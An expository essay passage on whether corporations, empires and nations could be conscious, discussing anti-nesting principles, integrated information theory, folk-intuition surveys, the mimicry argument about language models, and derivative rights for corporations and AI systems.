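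*How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (Kammerer, 2015) proposes a narrower rule to avoid such cases. Roughly, a group is not conscious if it behaves like a conscious being only because some members have conscious thoughts about the group and need those thoughts to do their jobs. A car and its driver behave intelligently together because the driver thinks about where the car is going, so we have no reason to credit the pair with a mind of its own. The creatures in Block's example can imitate neurons without thinking about you, so the rule allows that you are conscious. A governor of Bengal, however, could hardly have done his job without thinking about the Company, so the rule would probably count the Company as not conscious.

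Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, calls this the best defence of an anti-nesting principle he has seen, but raises three concerns. One is that the rule excludes less than it seems to. It permits conscious groups whose members do not need to think about the group. It might even permit a conscious United States, because people thinking of "the United States" may have in mind its government or land, not the network of people and computers he means.

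His second concern is about the word "need". Suppose Leo belongs to a conscious group and manages the video feeds that let it see part of an ocean trench. On Monday he has never heard of the group. On Tuesday he learns about it but works as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and keeps working only because he feels he owes it to the group. On Thursday he feels better. If Wednesday is the only day Leo needs to think about the group to do his job, the group goes blind to that part of the trench for that day, although its behaviour never changes.

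If Kammerer said that a job needs such thoughts only when nobody could do it without them, almost no job would qualify, because his own theory allows unconscious beings to do complicated work that would normally indicate consciousness. A workable standard may lie between the two, perhaps based on what the job normally involves and not on one worker's mood, but Kammerer would have to specify it.

The third concern is why anyone should accept the rule. Kammerer appeals to simplicity, arguing that we should not credit a group with consciousness if its members' mental states already explain what it does. Schwitzgebel replies that a person is conscious even though we could in principle explain her behaviour by describing her cells. Explanations in terms of groups are also often simpler. We can say that an army landed at one beach rather than another because that beach offered the clearest route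 to the capital, and listing the motives of every general and private would take far longer. The comparison with cells is weaker than it looks, because cells have no thoughts about the person, while people in an empire do have thoughts about it, and these explain much of what it does.

If an anti-nesting principle is correct, it rules out conscious empires, because their parts are conscious, but does not rule out conscious computers, because chips are not. It therefore works against anyone who wants to admit empires and exclude machines. If unconscious machines replaced the East India Company's staff, the principle would no longer rule out the company's being conscious.

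### How integrated is a corporation?

List thinks that corporations are agents but have little or no experience. He relies on integrated information theory, which measures integration by a quantity called Φ (phi). To find Φ, we divide a system into two parts and work out how much the next state of each depends on the other. We then look for the division where the parts depend on each other least, allowing for their sizes. Φ is the amount of dependence at that division.

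If two switches each reverse their own position at every step, neither depends on the other and Φ is 0. If each instead copies the other's last position, setting one at random makes the other's next position completely unpredictable. That is one bit of dependence in each direction, so Φ is 2 bits.

List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in an organisation:

- Large organisations consist of units that depend more on what happens inside them than on each other. London and Calcutta are a good example.
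- Even a central body such as a board of directors would keep working to some extent if part of it began to act at random, because the other members would adjust and the procedures would limit the damage.
- Individual members do most of the information processing.

List concludes that an organisation would have far less integrated information (Φ) than a mouse's brain. The exclusion postulate, which allows consciousness only where integration peaks, gives him a separate argument, since integration presumably peaks inside each member's head. His first argument assumes that consciousness requires high Φ, but not that high Φ guarantees consciousness. He can therefore accept the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's example of a system with very high Φ that only does mechanical calculations.

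The argument depends on integrated information theory, which is controversial, and nobody has measured Φ in a corporation. Max Kramer replies in *What it might be like to be a group agent* (2021) that groups could in principle reach the necessary integration, though their experiences would probably be very unlike ours. Groups have a better chance of being conscious under global workspace theory, another leading theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a system makes it widely available to its specialised parts. List acknowledges that an organisation could do this, but objects that the theory does not explain why widely available information should feel like anything. But integrated information theory does not explain why integration should feel like anything either.

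The theory also treats corporations and computers alike. In his later paper on AI, List says that neither existing corporations nor conventional computers have the fast, dense feedback of a mammal's cortex. This would exclude both from consciousness, though not from agency or intelligence, without making living material a requirement.

### What people say about corporate feelings

Much of the resistance to the idea that nations could be conscious comes from intuition. Knobe and Prinz (2008), in *Intuitions about consciousness*, studied how people describe the mental states of groups. In one experiment, people rated ten sentences about an imaginary firm, Acme Corporation, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five described beliefs, plans and decisions, and five described experiences.

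In *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Sytsma and Machery repeated this with 51 people at the University of Pittsburgh. They gave another 22 people sentences about Acme's behaviour instead. The table shows the average for each set of five sentences.

| Type of sentence | Example | Knobe and Prinz | Sytsma and Machery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and plans | Acme wants to change its corporate image | 6.2 | 6.0 |
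| Experiences | Acme is feeling excruciating pain | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Things companies do | Acme is suing GenCorp | – | 6.5 |
| Things only individuals do | Acme is eating a burrito with hot sauce | – | 1.5 |

Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily credit companies with thoughts but not with feelings. Another of their experiments compared similar sentences with and without the word "feeling". "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, while "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored 2.8. But the first sentence also includes what the company regrets, which may be why it sounds more natural.

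Knobe and Prinz thought people were reacting to what a company is made of. People were quite willing to say that a chair given a mind by a sorceress could feel happy or sad, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme. A chair is physically even less like a human than a company is, so Knobe and Prinz suggested that people object specifically to attributing feelings to things composed of other agents. If so, ordinary intuition contains something like an anti-nesting principle.

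Sytsma and Machery suggest a simpler explanation, that "Acme is experiencing great joy" may sound odd for the same reason as "Acme is eating a burrito", because a company cannot smile, laugh or cry any more than it can eat. People probably imagine that an enchanted chair can show its feelings somehow. To test whether people care about composition, researchers would have to describe a group and an individual that behave in the same way. The objection is strong, and their burrito results support it, but those results do not prove that behaviour is the whole explanation.

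These intuitions may not be universal either. In *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?* (2010), Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian cite earlier research in which people in East Asia were far more willing than people in the West to ascribe agency to groups. They concluded from their own evidence that the intuition that groups have no experiences is "to some extent, culturally specific rather than universally held". This weakens arguments like Block's that start from how absurd a conscious nation seems, but it does not make conscious nations more likely, since a widespread belief that companies have feelings could also be mistaken.

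### Mimicry

We usually judge whether something is conscious by its behaviour. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel argues that we should trust behaviour less when it is mimicry. Viceroy butterflies have wings like those of monarch butterflies, which are toxic, and predators that have learnt to avoid monarchs avoid viceroys too. Once we know that the viceroy is a mimic, we need evidence other than its wings to conclude that it is toxic.

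Language models fit this pattern. Developers first train them to imitate human writing, which readers treat as a sign of a mind. This training explains why a model sounds like a conscious person, whether or not it is conscious. By contrast, the Go program AlphaGo learnt to win by playing against itself, rather than learning to look like a Go player. Current chatbots lie between the two, because developers also reward them for correct answers. In early 2026 Schwitzgebel still thought that their human-sounding words came mainly from imitation. The more a model learns from succeeding at tasks in the world, the less the argument will apply to it.

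*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects that if a machine matched a person on every test we could perform, it would be inconsistent to call only the person conscious, since our evidence would be the same for both. But we also have evidence about how each came to behave as it does. A zookeeper who has watched someone paint stripes on a mule can consistently doubt that it is a zebra, even if it looks exactly like one.

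The mimicry argument gives less reason to doubt that an empire is conscious. Empires collect taxes, guard frontiers and bargain with their neighbours because this helps them survive, not because it makes them look like people. The difference does not depend on what a system is made of. The argument would not apply to a computer that learnt entirely from its own successes, but it would apply to a company whose social media account pretends to be a chatty friend. It also applies to Block's imaginary nation, which, unlike real nations, is a mimic.

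An empire may not be conscious even though this argument does not apply to it. The argument does not apply to AlphaGo either, and few people think AlphaGo has experiences. An empire's words are also poor evidence of consciousness, because people write them. A government's declaration of outrage may be evidence that somebody in the foreign ministry was outraged, but it is very weak evidence that the state was.

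### Rights without feelings

Whether an empire has experiences matters more for how we should treat it than for what it can do. List distinguishes two kinds of rights. A being has non-derivative rights because it matters in itself, as humans and probably many animals do. It has derivative rights because giving it those rights is useful to others. A university needs to own buildings and employ staff to teach, so we let it do both, but nobody thinks we owe this to the university for its own sake.

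List proposes that only beings with experiences, or the potential for them, can have non-derivative rights. Corporations and AI systems could still have derivative rights and legal personhood if this serves the interests of those who matter in themselves. Legal personhood lets them make contracts, own property and appear in court. This view gives List a reason to criticise the US Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which gave corporations broad rights to spend money on political speech. If corporations feel nothing, we should judge such a right only by what it does for people.

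Responsibility does not depend on experience in the same way. List thinks an agent can be responsible for what it does if it can make moral judgements, has the necessary information and controls its choices. An oil company with an ethics committee might meet these conditions, so we could blame it for a spill even if it had no experiences that called for sympathy.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) separates legal from moral status in much the same way. Corporations can act in law without having moral status, while animals may have moral status but in most countries cannot act in law. Brensing proposes that AI systems should run their own companies inside holding companies that people control. Governments could grant the systems this legal status without deciding whether they are conscious, and could withdraw it later. Withdrawing it would be much harder to justify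 if the systems turned out to have experiences.

If Schwitzgebel is right about the United States, we may have duties to countries themselves as well as to their people. He says he does not know whether ExxonMobil would then be conscious too, or whether it would have rights. On List's view, the end of the East India Company in 1874 could have wronged its shareholders, its staff or its former subjects, but not the Company itself. List thinks it unlikely that anyone could ever organise a corporation to process information as a cortex does, but he does not rule out that a computer could process information that way. Such a computer might deserve protection for its own sake, even though a far more capable empire did not.
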